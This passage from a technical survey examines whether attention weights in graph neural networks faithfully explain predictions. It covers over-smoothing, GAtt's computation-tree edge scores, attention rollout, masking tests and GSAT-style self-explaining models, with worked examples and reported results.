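where 𝒜 is the normalised adjacency matrix, W^(ℓ) and Θ^(ℓ) are learned matrices, and Λ holds one number λ_i between 0 and 1 for each node. A node with λ_i = 0.3 gives a coefficient of 0.7 to its own raw features and 0.3 to its neighbours' vectors. They proved that the differences between node vectors stay above a positive minimum at any depth. A weight on one of these vectors still covers a neighbourhood, but the central node always has a part in it.

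### Learned edge weights

Edge attention changes the mixing by making some steps of the walk more likely than others. If every inner node on the path gives itself a weight of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, the middle node's own share after three layers is 0.56. If the weights favour the neighbours, that share can be close to zero after one layer. The depth of a GAT therefore limits its receptive field, but the trained weights determine how much each node in that field contributes to the vector.

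Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to such networks by replacing the walk's equal probabilities with the learned weights. This treats the weights as constants, although in a GAT they depend on the features. Suppose a node has two neighbours with values 1 and 3, and each neighbour's attention score equals its value. The softmax weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the weighted average is 2.76. Raising the first value from 1 to 1.1 lowers the average to 2.75, because weight shifts from the second neighbour to the first. A biased random walk can't represent this negative effect, so a node's influence in a GAT can differ substantially from the value the walk gives. Multiplying attention matrices from successive layers has the same limitation.

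*Just Jump* (Fey, 2019) lets a node use attention to choose among the vectors its neighbours had at all earlier layers, which gives it more control over how far away its information comes from. A node's early vectors mix in less information from other nodes than its late ones. Fey plotted influence for one paper in Cora, a citation network, using five-layer models. A GCN that selects among layers only at the end drew almost entirely on the paper itself and one nearby paper, and misclassified the paper. Fey's model drew on more distant papers and classified it correctly. The final attention weights in Fey's model mostly favoured early layers, which suggests that nearby information was enough for most papers. The influence plot is weaker evidence, since Fey chose a node that only the new model classified correctly.

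### Over-smoothing in networks with attention

When averaging continues long enough, all the walks in a connected graph approach the same distribution, wherever they started. The node vectors then become nearly identical, which researchers call over-smoothing. The choice of attention weights then makes almost no difference, as with the near-identical word vectors in the text models.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, calculated how fast the nodes' vectors become alike in networks with fixed averaging and no activation functions. Each layer eventually multiplies the differences between nodes, relative to the vectors' overall size, by the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the averaging matrix. For the five-node path this is 5/6, so ten layers reduce the differences to roughly a sixth. If every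 node is joined to every other, the eigenvalue is 0 and one layer makes all the vectors identical. They also proved that convergence is slower with layer-to-layer residual connections, for several common distributions of the learned matrices.

Some researchers had hoped that attention would prevent over-smoothing by giving irrelevant neighbours small weights. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, proved that it can't under four assumptions:

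- The graph is connected and not bipartite, or has an edge from each node to itself.
- The function that computes the attention scores is continuous.
- The products of the learned matrices stay bounded as the network gets deeper.
- The activation function never enlarges a number or changes its sign.

In the proof, attention can't reduce an edge's weight to zero. The assumptions keep the vectors bounded, so the scores are bounded too, and the softmax then keeps every weight above a fixed positive minimum. For example, if all scores lie between −2 and 2 and a node has five neighbours, each neighbour gets a weight of at least about 0.0046. Every layer therefore mixes vectors along every edge, and over many layers even small weights make the vectors converge exponentially, although for ReLU the proof needs a further condition on how regularly negative values occur.

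Wu and colleagues trained 128-layer networks on six datasets and found exponential smoothing in both GATs and GCNs, with GATs smoothing significantly more slowly. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, Balasubramanian (2026) found that on three graphs of university web pages, the GAT's vectors collapsed more than those of a GCN of the same depth and width. Wu and colleagues measured how far the vectors were from their common average, while Balasubramanian measured how much of their variation fits into four dimensions. The two results are compatible because vectors can stay far apart and still vary in only a few directions.

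Ayday, Yang and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for GATs with random parameters, infinitely many heads and infinitely wide layers. They consider a graph with two equal communities, where p is the probability of an edge within a community and q the probability of an edge between them. The difference between the communities survives at any depth if

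F = 2(p² − pq + q²) / (p + q)² ≥ 1

which requires p to be at least about 3.7 times q. GCNs lose the difference whatever the values of p and q. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' proof, because the formula for F leaves out the softmax. Without it, weights can be zero or negative, so they no longer have a positive minimum. It is therefore weak evidence about ordinary GATs. For transformers, *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) reports that a 16-layer model kept 51% of the initial diversity of its node vectors, and 73% with an added gate that lets a head bypass the averaging.

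In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mistaken a different problem for an effect of averaging. They ran 128-layer networks with some steps switched off. With the learned matrices and ReLU, the vectors became similar exponentially fast even without averaging, because they all shrank towards zero. Averaging alone had a much weaker effect. With skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the features at each layer, their GCNs kept stable accuracy at up to 1,024 layers.

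This is good evidence that deep GNNs can be accurate, but an accurate network's vectors can still contain little information about their own nodes. In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave every node in a graph the same input features. GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their usual accuracy on all five datasets, using only differences that came from the edges. A large attention weight in such a network couldn't reflect anything in the node's own features.

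Over-smoothing is a problem of deep networks, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* notes that GNNs rarely have more than six layers. Information from different nodes starts to mix much earlier. In a three-layer network, each node's vector can draw on 53 nodes and still be easy to tell apart from the others.

### Whole neighbourhoods kept or dropped

Neighbouring nodes draw on many of the same inputs, so their vectors tend to be similar before over-smoothing is complete. After two layers on the five-node path, node 2's vector mixes the five nodes' inputs in shares of 0.28, 0.39, 0.22, 0.11 and 0. Two thirds of this mixture is the same as the middle node's. If attention scores are a projection of these vectors, the shared two thirds contributes equally to both nodes' scores, and only the remaining third can make the scores differ.

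This mixing could help explain why Knyazev and colleagues saw nearby nodes get similar weights, so that pooling kept or dropped an entire local neighbourhood. They didn't measure how much of the similarity came from mixing. Some may come from the data, since adjacent patches of a digit often have the same brightness and would get similar weights even from raw features. A fair test would compare how much neighbours' weights differ at layer 0 and at deeper layers of the same network.

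When mixing is the cause, the highlighted region can be larger than the part of the graph that matters. One unusual node can raise the scores of all its neighbours, and pooling then keeps the whole group. Conversely, pooling may drop an important node whose features remain in the vectors of the neighbours it keeps.

### When the neighbourhood is the right explanation

A weight that refers to a neighbourhood can be appropriate. In the triangle-counting task, no node is important by itself, because a triangle consists of three nodes and the edges between them. Knyazev and colleagues similarly argue for attending to a connected chain of amino acids in a protein, because the chain helps to distinguish enzymes from other proteins. An explanation that named a single amino acid would identify only part of the cause.

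A large attention weight can still refer mostly to the right atoms after three layers of averaging, as it does for the nitrogen in a mutagenic molecule's NO₂ group. The nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens and a ring carbon. If the graph leaves out hydrogen atoms, one layer of averaging makes the nitrogen's vector an equal mix of its own features and those of its three neighbors, so the NO₂ group supplies 75% of it. The group's share is still 75% after two layers and 69% after three.

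How well a neighbourhood-level explanation fits depends on how much of the neighbourhood produced the attention weight, which cannot be determined from the weight alone. The same weight on the nitrogen atom could result from the network detecting the NO₂ group, responding to nitrogen alone, or using the carbon ring. Readers who know some chemistry will naturally attribute the weight to the NO₂ group, whether or not the network used it. Calling the weight neighbourhood-level is therefore only a first step, and identifying which part of the neighbourhood matters requires examining the network's behaviour.

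### Checking by masking inputs

A test for this masks the raw features, runs the whole network again and records the change in its output. Masking the deep vector instead would remove the entire mixture at once and give no information about its parts. For the nitrogen, the test masks the three atoms of the NO₂ group one at a time and then together. If the output is a score that each atom can change by at most 1, the results separate four cases:

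| What the output depends on | Nitrogen masked | Each oxygen masked alone | All three masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nitrogen only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The number of these atoms | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three being present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one being present | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the weight can be interpreted as applying to its own node. In the third, the group acts as a unit, and a neighbourhood-level explanation is correct. In the fourth, masking single nodes isn't enough because each atom seems irrelevant when the other two can replace it. The removal test that Knyazev and colleagues used would miss this case because it removes one node at a time. If even masking the full receptive field hardly changes the output, the large weight is misleading at any level.

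Masking 53 nodes is likely to change the output whether or not the large attention weights were in the right place. The change therefore needs to be compared with the change from masking neighbourhoods of about the same size that received small weights. Replacing features with those of nodes from other graphs is usually safer than setting them to zero, since zeros may be unlike anything in the training data.

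The mask also has to match the kind of cause being tested. A triangle depends on edges, so the test should delete an edge and recompute the nodes' degrees. In a GAT, masking an input changes both the vectors and the attention weights. Repeating the test with the original attention weights fixed separates the two effects. If the output changes only when the weights can change, the masked node affected the output through how much attention other nodes received, and its features contributed little to the vectors that the network combined.

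## Tracing edge attention through several layers back to the input

In a GAT with several layers, each edge has a weight in every layer, so anyone who wants one number per edge has to combine them. The last layer's weights apply to mixtures of several nodes' features, but the earlier layers' weights can help trace which nodes contributed to those mixtures.

### Averaging over layers

The simplest way to combine the weights is to average them. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) used this as a baseline for *GNNExplainer*, their method that searches for a small subgraph that preserves a prediction. They trained a GAT and scored each edge by its average weight across all layers. They averaged because cycles can make a node both a one-hop and a two-hop neighbour of another, which left it unclear which layer's weight to use.

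On synthetic graphs with known answers, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives. The comparison with attention isn't quite like for like, because the attention scores came from a separately trained GAT, not from the GNN that GNNExplainer explained.

The line a–b–c shows a problem with averaging attention weights across layers. Suppose a two-layer GAT runs on it, every node has an edge to itself, and each node weights its incoming edges equally. Edges into a or c then have weight 1/2, and edges into b have weight 1/3. The edge from b to c has the same average weight as the edge from b to a, 1/2. But nothing b sends to c can affect a's final vector, because a message that reaches c in the first layer can return to b in the second and would need a third layer to reach a.

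Ying and colleagues objected that attention weights are the same no matter which node's label is being explained. This is a fair criticism of averaging the weights, but the same weights can be combined differently for each target node.

Averaging also leaves out what happens to a message after it crosses an edge. If the edge from c to b has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer but the edge from b to a has a weight of only 0.1 in the second, the route from c to a has a combined weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The average for the edge from c to b could still be 0.9.

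### The computation tree

Shin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, address both problems with the computation tree, a diagram of everything that goes into one node's final vector. The target node is the root. Its children are the target itself and its neighbours, whose vectors the last layer combined. Each child's own children are the nodes whose vectors the previous layer combined, and so on down to the raw features.

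In the two-layer example, the root of node a's tree has two children, a and b. The child a has children a and b, and the child b has children a, b and c. The edge from b to a occurs twice in the tree, once in each layer. The edge from c to b occurs once, in the first layer, and the edge from b to c doesn't occur.

Edges near the target tend to occur more often than distant ones. Shin and colleagues tested 11 datasets and in every one found a negative rank correlation (−0.26 to −0.99) between an edge's distance from the target and its number of occurrences.

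### How GAtt scores an edge

Their method, GAtt, scores an edge for a given target in three steps:

1. Find every occurrence of the edge in the target's computation tree.
2. At each occurrence, multiply the edge's weight by all the later weights on the route to the target.
3. Add up the products.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer GAT trained on a synthetic graph called Infection, in which the task is to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The target is node 27, and the edge comes from its neighbour, node 40. In the last layer this edge has a weight of 0.25 and leads straight to the root. In the first layer it has a weight of 0.9, but the message then has to pass through node 27's edge to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25. The score is

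0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

Averaging the two weights would give 0.575. The average does not scale down the first-layer weight of 0.9, although the second layer keeps only a quarter of what node 27 received.

The table shows the scores for the line a–b–c with equal weights:

| Edge | Average | GAtt, target a | GAtt, target c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b to a | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| c to b | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
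| a to b | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| b to c | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

Nobody has to draw the tree to calculate these scores. Let A(m) be the matrix of attention weights in layer m, where the entry in row j and column i is the weight that node j gives to node i. For a network with L layers, the score of the edge from i to j for target v is

φ_ij^v = Σ_m [A(L) A(L−1) ⋯ A(m+1)]_vj · [A(m)]_ji

where m runs from 1 to L, and the product in the first bracket is the identity matrix when m = L. The first factor adds up all routes from j to v through the later layers, and the second is the weight of the edge itself.

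GAtt's score for an edge is the expected number of times that a random walk crosses it, where the walk starts at the target and follows the attention weights back through the layers. The walk takes L steps, so the scores of all edges, including self-loops, add up to L.

A GAtt score can also mix two kinds of evidence. For node 27, 0.225 of the score comes from the first layer, where the edge carried node 40's raw features, and 0.25 comes from the second, where it carried a vector that already included the features of node 40's neighbours. More than half of the score therefore reflects a neighbourhood, although GAtt assigns all of it to one edge.

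### Attention rollout

The matrix products in GAtt resemble attention rollout, an earlier method for transformers, where each token of a text can attend to the others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed the method, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a token in a later layer and adds up the products. In matrix form, this is the product of all the layers' attention matrices. To account for residual connections, rollout first replaces each matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity.

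Rollout scores input tokens, whereas GAtt scores edges. On the line a–b–c, multiplying the two attention matrices gives a, b and c shares of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17 in a's final vector. These shares sum to 1, and each refers to one node's input. GAtt doesn't add the identity matrix because a GAT already includes each node's edge to itself in the softmax. A GAT with extra residual connections would need a correction like the one in rollout.

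Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation between this change and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

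This is good evidence that tracing attention back to the input can recover information that is missing from the weights in deep layers. It also fits the pattern in the older text models, where attention explained predictions better when the network applied it early. But the benefit may depend on the task. On a model that classifies film reviews, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer.

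Rollout scores can also depend less on the target as layers are added. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix. On the line a–b–c, the coefficient is 0.5 after one layer and 0.25 after two. When it is close to zero, every target has nearly the same ranking of inputs, so the objection to averaging applies here too.

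In transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar data, the rows of the product of the attention matrices became more alike as more layers were included. They warn that this isn't evidence that the model has learned anything, since multiplying such matrices can alone produce the effect. GAtt is less prone to this problem because its term for the last layer involves no multiplication, so edges that lead directly into the target node keep their full weight.

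### Testing GAtt by reducing attention

Shin and colleagues tested the faithfulness of GAtt on four citation networks and three small graphs of university web pages. They trained GATs and GATv2s with two and three layers and a single head. In each dataset they picked 100 target nodes at random, and for every edge that could affect a target, they reduced its attention and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and each edge's score, with the two-layer result first and the three-layer result second:

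| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, averaging | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Largest citation network | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | −0.06 / −0.03 |
| Cornell | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.02 / −0.05 |
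| Texas | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.15 | −0.04 / 0.05 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.03 |

For the original GAT, GAtt's improvement over averaging is large and consistent. For GATv2, GAtt's correlations are so low that its scores barely predict the size of an edge's effect. On Wisconsin with three layers, random scores had a slightly higher correlation (0.04) than either method.

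The original GAT may be the exception. Shin and colleagues also tried two versions of SuperGAT, which computes its attention scores partly or wholly from dot products between node vectors. On Cora the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.17.

GATv2 looks better on a second measure, the AUC for identifying edges that change the predicted class when their attention is reduced. On Cora with two layers, GAtt scored 96% for GATv2 and averaging scored 62%. GAtt may therefore find the few edges that can change a prediction, even though it is poor at estimating how much the others matter. But edges next to the target are probably the most likely to change its label, and GAtt scores these edges higher whatever the attention weights are. Running GAtt with equal weights in place of the learned ones would show how much of the 96% comes from distance alone, but Shin and colleagues compared GAtt only with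 averaging and random scores.

The high correlations for GAT also look weaker when calculated from ranks. On the largest citation network, with 169,343 papers, the ordinary correlation for the two-layer GAT was 0.78, but the rank correlation was only 0.26. The ordinary correlation depends heavily on a few edges with large effects, so GAtt seems to have found those edges without ordering the rest well.

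### What the test changes

Shin and colleagues set an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax instead of deleting the edge, to avoid producing unfamiliar graphs. But an edge with a score of zero still has a positive weight after the softmax. Suppose a node has two incoming edges with scores of 2 and −2, which give weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Setting the first score to zero lowers that edge's weight only to 0.88, and setting the second to zero instead raises that edge's weight to 0.12.

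An edge with a high attention score gets a large reduction, while one with a score near zero hardly changes, so some of the correlation between attention and effect is built into this kind of test. The test neither deletes edges nor blocks their messages, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that those two interventions can favour different rankings.

The masking could also help explain why GATv2 did so much worse. In the original GAT, LeakyReLU is the last step before the softmax, so it would typically shrink a score of −2 to −0.4. Masking then sets the score to zero, which raises its exponential from 0.67 to 1. In GATv2, LeakyReLU comes earlier, so the score can stay at −2, and masking raises its exponential from 0.14 to 1. An edge with very little attention could therefore have a large effect in the test, because masking increased its attention.

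Shin and colleagues give a different explanation, that GAT's fixed ranking of neighbours makes its attention behave more predictably. Both explanations could be true. Repeating the test with edges deleted, or with their messages blocked, would help to distinguish them.

### Which parts of GAtt matter

To find out why GAtt beats averaging, Shin and colleagues removed one part of it at a time. The first variant adds up an edge's weights in the tree without multiplying them by later weights, which gives 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15 for the edge from node 40 to node 27. The second multiplies but takes the average over the edge's occurrences instead of the sum, which gives 0.475 / 2 ≈ 0.24. These are the correlations for the original GAT:

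| Dataset and layers | GAtt | No multiplication | Average over occurrences | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

In the two-layer models, adding up the weights in the target's tree achieves most of the improvement over averaging. Multiplying by the later weights matters more in three-layer models, where more of them lie between an edge and the target. So the biggest problem with averaging seems to be that it scores edges without regard to the target, at least in shallow networks.

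When a model has several heads, Shin and colleagues average the weights over the heads before applying GAtt. In two-layer models, this made little difference on Cora and Citeseer. In three-layer models with eight heads, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. Many GATs used in practice have several heads, so the single-head results may be somewhat optimistic.

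GAtt can also explain a prediction for a whole graph. If the readout is a sum, an edge's score for the graph is the sum of its scores for each target node. On MUTAG, GAtt's AUC for finding edges that change the prediction was 87%, compared with 47% for averaging. On a dataset of contacts between people in a hospital, the AUCs were 60% and 57%, respectively.

### Known answers and other explainers

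The tests of explanation accuracy used two synthetic graphs. In BA-Shapes, 80 five-node "houses" hang from a larger random graph, the task is to identify each node's position in a house, and the edges of the houses are the correct explanation. In Infection, the correct explanation is the path from the nearest infected node to the target. The table gives the AUC in percent for three-layer models:

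| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 95.9 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 86.3 |
| Averaging | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 47.2 |
| Saliency | 95.6 | 96.3 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.3 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 78.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 89.2 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 76.1 |
| PGExplainer | 82.9 | 50.0 | 71.7 | 81.8 |
| FastDnX | 99.2 | 99.2 | 65.7 | 50.6 |

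Saliency uses the gradient of the output, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. PGExplainer trains a separate network to predict edge masks, while FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the GNN.

GAtt was the only method that did well in all four columns. In Infection, however, it scored lower for the GATv2 than for the GAT, and poor training can't explain the difference. The GATv2's attention weights were less useful for finding the infection path, even though the model classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for the GAT.

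Both tasks also suit a method that favours nearby edges. A target inside a house is surrounded by the house's edges, and an infection path always ends at the target. Shin and colleagues noticed that GAtt strongly emphasised the closest edges even within the houses, where all the edges count equally as correct. An edge two or three steps away can therefore get a low score even if the prediction depends on it.

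The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to methods that search for a mask. *ATEX-CF* (2026) reports that CF-GNNExplainer, a mask-based method that looks for graph changes that would alter the prediction, is often unstable on GATs and graph transformers. In a GCN, the output of each convolution changes in proportion to the mask, whereas in an attention model the mask also passes through LeakyReLU and softmax. Part of GAtt's lead over GNNExplainer and PGExplainer could come from the same difficulty.

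### What a product of weights leaves out

GAtt and rollout trace attention weights, but the network also multiplies the vectors by learned matrices on the way. In a GAT without activation functions, and with the attention weights held fixed, a route from input node i to the target contributes

(product of the attention weights) × (product of the matrices W) × x_i

GAtt keeps only the first factor, the product of the attention weights. Suppose node i has a large value in one feature and zeros in the others, and the second layer's matrix multiplies that feature by zero. If the attention weights on the route are 0.9 and 0.5, the route adds 0.45 to an edge's score but contributes nothing to the output.

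He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, with two colleagues, derived the full contribution of an edge for networks that take a plain sum over neighbours and have no activation functions. For the edge from i to j in layer ℓ, it is

C(i, j) = (∂z_v / ∂x_j^(ℓ)) · (∂x_j^(ℓ) / ∂x_i^(ℓ−1)) · x_i^(ℓ−1)

where z_v is the output at the target. Reading from right to left, the factors are the vector that i sends, how strongly j's new vector responds to it, and how strongly the output responds to j. The contributions of all edges in a layer add up to the output, and removing an edge from that layer changes the output by exactly its contribution. With activation functions, the equality is no longer exact.

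Contributions under this formula can also be negative, unlike attention products. In a task used by He and Mishne, the model predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and most nodes in the graph are grey. Edge gradients were positive for one colour, negative for the other and close to zero for grey. An attention model might well give red and blue neighbours equally large weights, and GAtt would then show that both colours matter but not that they push the prediction in opposite directions.

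GAtt also can't explain why a model chose one class over another, because its scores depend only on the attention weights and are therefore the same for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about rollout in image models. For transformers, a method called GAE addresses this by multiplying the attention weights by gradients before applying rollout. However, *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) explains that GAE uses only positive gradients, so it still discards evidence against a class.

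### Scoring whole routes

Another family of methods scores complete routes through the layers and includes the feature transformations. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which applies layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, so that the final shares add up to the output. GAtt's scores, by contrast, add up to the number of layers whatever the model predicts. *FlowX* (2022) also scores routes, called message flows, and *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) applies relevance propagation to a tree of messages in graphs that change over time.

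A route also shows in which layer the network used an edge, whereas GAtt adds the layers together.

The drawback is that the number of routes multiplies with each layer. If every node receives messages from four neighbours and itself, 125 routes lead to a target after three layers and 3,125 after five. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a search that finds the most relevant routes in polynomial time, without checking them all. The search is exact for routes between single neurons but approximate for routes between nodes.

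He and Mishne replaced the approximation with an exact search. Their search recovered 99.1% of the correct infection paths on a version of Infection, using a four-layer GNN that sums over neighbours. The approximate search recovered 91.1% in about the same time. The result shows that gradients alone can identify a path through four layers almost every time when a network has learned the task. It doesn't show how well route scores would work for a GAT, because the network had no attention weights and its predictions on the test graph were perfect.

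## Weights computed from deep features and applied to the input graph

GAtt has to trace attention back through the layers because a GAT applies new weights in each one. Most self-explainable GNNs apply their weights only to the input graph, at layer 0. A deep network scores every edge or node from deep features, the scores mask the input graph, and a classifier predicts from what is left.

This design seems to combine the advantages of early and late attention. A score computed from raw features can't distinguish the nitrogen in an NO₂ group from any other nitrogen atom, but after one layer of message passing, the nitrogen's vector also describes its two oxygens. The weights still apply to individual atoms and bonds, so a chemist can read the explanation as a part of the molecule rather than a set of overlapping neighbourhoods.

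### Graph Stochastic Attention

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which later work on self-explainable GNNs often uses as its main comparison. Each training pass has four steps:

1. **Encode:** a GNN runs on the whole input graph and produces a vector h_u for each node u.
2. **Score:** a small network with a sigmoid at the end turns each pair [h_u ‖ h_v] into a probability p_uv for the edge between u and v.
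3. **Sample:** the model keeps each edge with probability p_uv and drops it otherwise. A yes-or-no draw has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.
4. **Predict:** the same GNN, with a different last layer, runs on the raw node features and the sampled edges.

The loss adds a penalty on the probabilities:

L = L_task + β Σ [p_uv log(p_uv / r) + (1 − p_uv) log((1 − p_uv) / (1 − r))]

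The sum runs over all edges, β sets the strength of the penalty, and r is a fixed number, 0.7 by default. For one edge, the penalty is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.09 at p = 0.5, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. If an edge doesn't help the prediction, its probability therefore drifts towards 0.7, not 0, and the model drops it at random in 30% of passes. If the prediction depends on an edge, dropping it that often causes errors, so training raises its probability despite the penalty. The explanation consists of the edges with p close to 1.

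The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a model should keep what it needs to predict the label and as little else as possible. Formally, it maximises

I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G)

where G is the input graph, G_S the masked graph, Y the label, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The second term is too hard to compute exactly, so Miao and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it. Unlike a limit on size, this doesn't assume that every graph's explanation is equally large or forms one connected piece.

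The reported gains are up to 20% in explanation AUC and up to 5% in accuracy. The table gives the explanation AUC in percent for models based on GIN. In BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node ring, which determines its class. In Spurious-Motif, a small pattern also determines the class, but in a fraction b of the training graphs, the rest of the graph matches the class too. In the test graphs, the rest of the graph is unrelated to the class.

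| Dataset | Best earlier method | GSAT | GSAT started from a trained GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 92.5 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| MUTAG | 91.0 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Digits (MNIST-75sp) | 73.1 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 83.6 |

On Spurious-Motif, GSAT clearly beat the earlier methods only when it started from a trained GNN. Starting this way gave better explanations than training from scratch but lower prediction accuracy (40% to 47%, against 44% to 53%), so explanation accuracy and prediction accuracy don't always improve together.

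The random sampling seems to matter more than the penalty. With b = 0.5, the AUC was 80% for the full model, 66% without the penalty, 60% without sampling and 63% without either. This makes sense because a fixed weight of 0.7 still lets every message through, and later layers can undo the scaling. With PNA, a GNN that merges messages in several ways at once, the AUC fell only from 83% to 79% when Miao and colleagues removed both the sampling and the penalty.

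### Soft masks and averages over subgraphs

GSAT's probabilities describe a whole range of possible subgraphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, argue that the prediction should be the average over all of them:

F(p; G) = Σ_S f(S) · Π_(e in S) p_e · Π_(e not in S) (1 − p_e)

Here S is a subgraph, f(S) is the classifier's output for it, and the products give the probability of sampling it. A graph with 30 edges has over a billion subgraphs, so models like GSAT run the classifier once on a soft graph, in which each edge's messages are multiplied by the edge's probability. Chen and colleagues show that this gives the average of f(S) only if the classifier is linear in the edge weights. A GNN with more than one layer doesn't meet this condition, even without activation functions.

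Suppose the edge between a and b has a probability of 0.5, and part of a's value travels to b in the first layer and back in the second. If the edge is present, that part returns in full; otherwise nothing does, so the average is 0.5. In the soft graph, the same part crosses an edge of weight 0.5 twice, which leaves 0.25. Activation functions can make the gap worse. A classifier that computes ReLU(w₁ + w₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when two particular edges are both present. If each edge independently has a probability of 0.5, the average output is 0.25, but the soft graph gives 0.

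Training adjusts the scores to suit the soft graph's predictions, so this error can also distort the explanation. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the attention weights with random ones of similar mean and spread and recording how far the predicted probabilities moved. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, the probabilities moved two to three times less for GSAT than for a simulated average over sampled subgraphs. A prediction that really depends on the explanation should change more when the explanation changes.

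Chen and colleagues propose two remedies. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing and leaves the edges unweighted in the others. GMT-sam samples several subgraphs, classifies each one and averages the results. Because this is slow, GMT-sam then freezes the scorer and trains a new classifier that needs only one pass per graph.

In runs with GIN on the three versions of Spurious-Motif, GSAT had an explanation AUC of 74%, 73% and 65%, GMT-lin had 76%, 77% and 81%, and GMT-sam had 86%, 85% and 73%. Retraining the classifier raised GMT-sam's accuracy from 47% to 60% at b = 0.5 but did not improve GSAT's, which suggests that GMT-sam's scorer selected better subgraphs.

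Both remedies make the prediction follow the mask more closely, but neither changes what the mask itself depends on.

### How the choice of mask can carry the answer

The scorer has seen the whole graph, so its decision to keep one node and not another can tell the classifier the answer. On the line a–b–c, suppose a and c have the same features in every graph, b is either 1 or −1, and the task is to predict b's sign. The scorer runs one layer of message passing, which gives a and c access to b's value, and then computes these scores:

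| Value of b | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Node kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −10 | a |
| −1 | −10 | −20 | 10 | c |

The classifier receives only the features of the kept node. It predicts "positive" if that node is *a* and "negative" if it is *c*, and the prediction is always correct. The explanation is always *a* or *c* and never includes *b*, the only node that matters.

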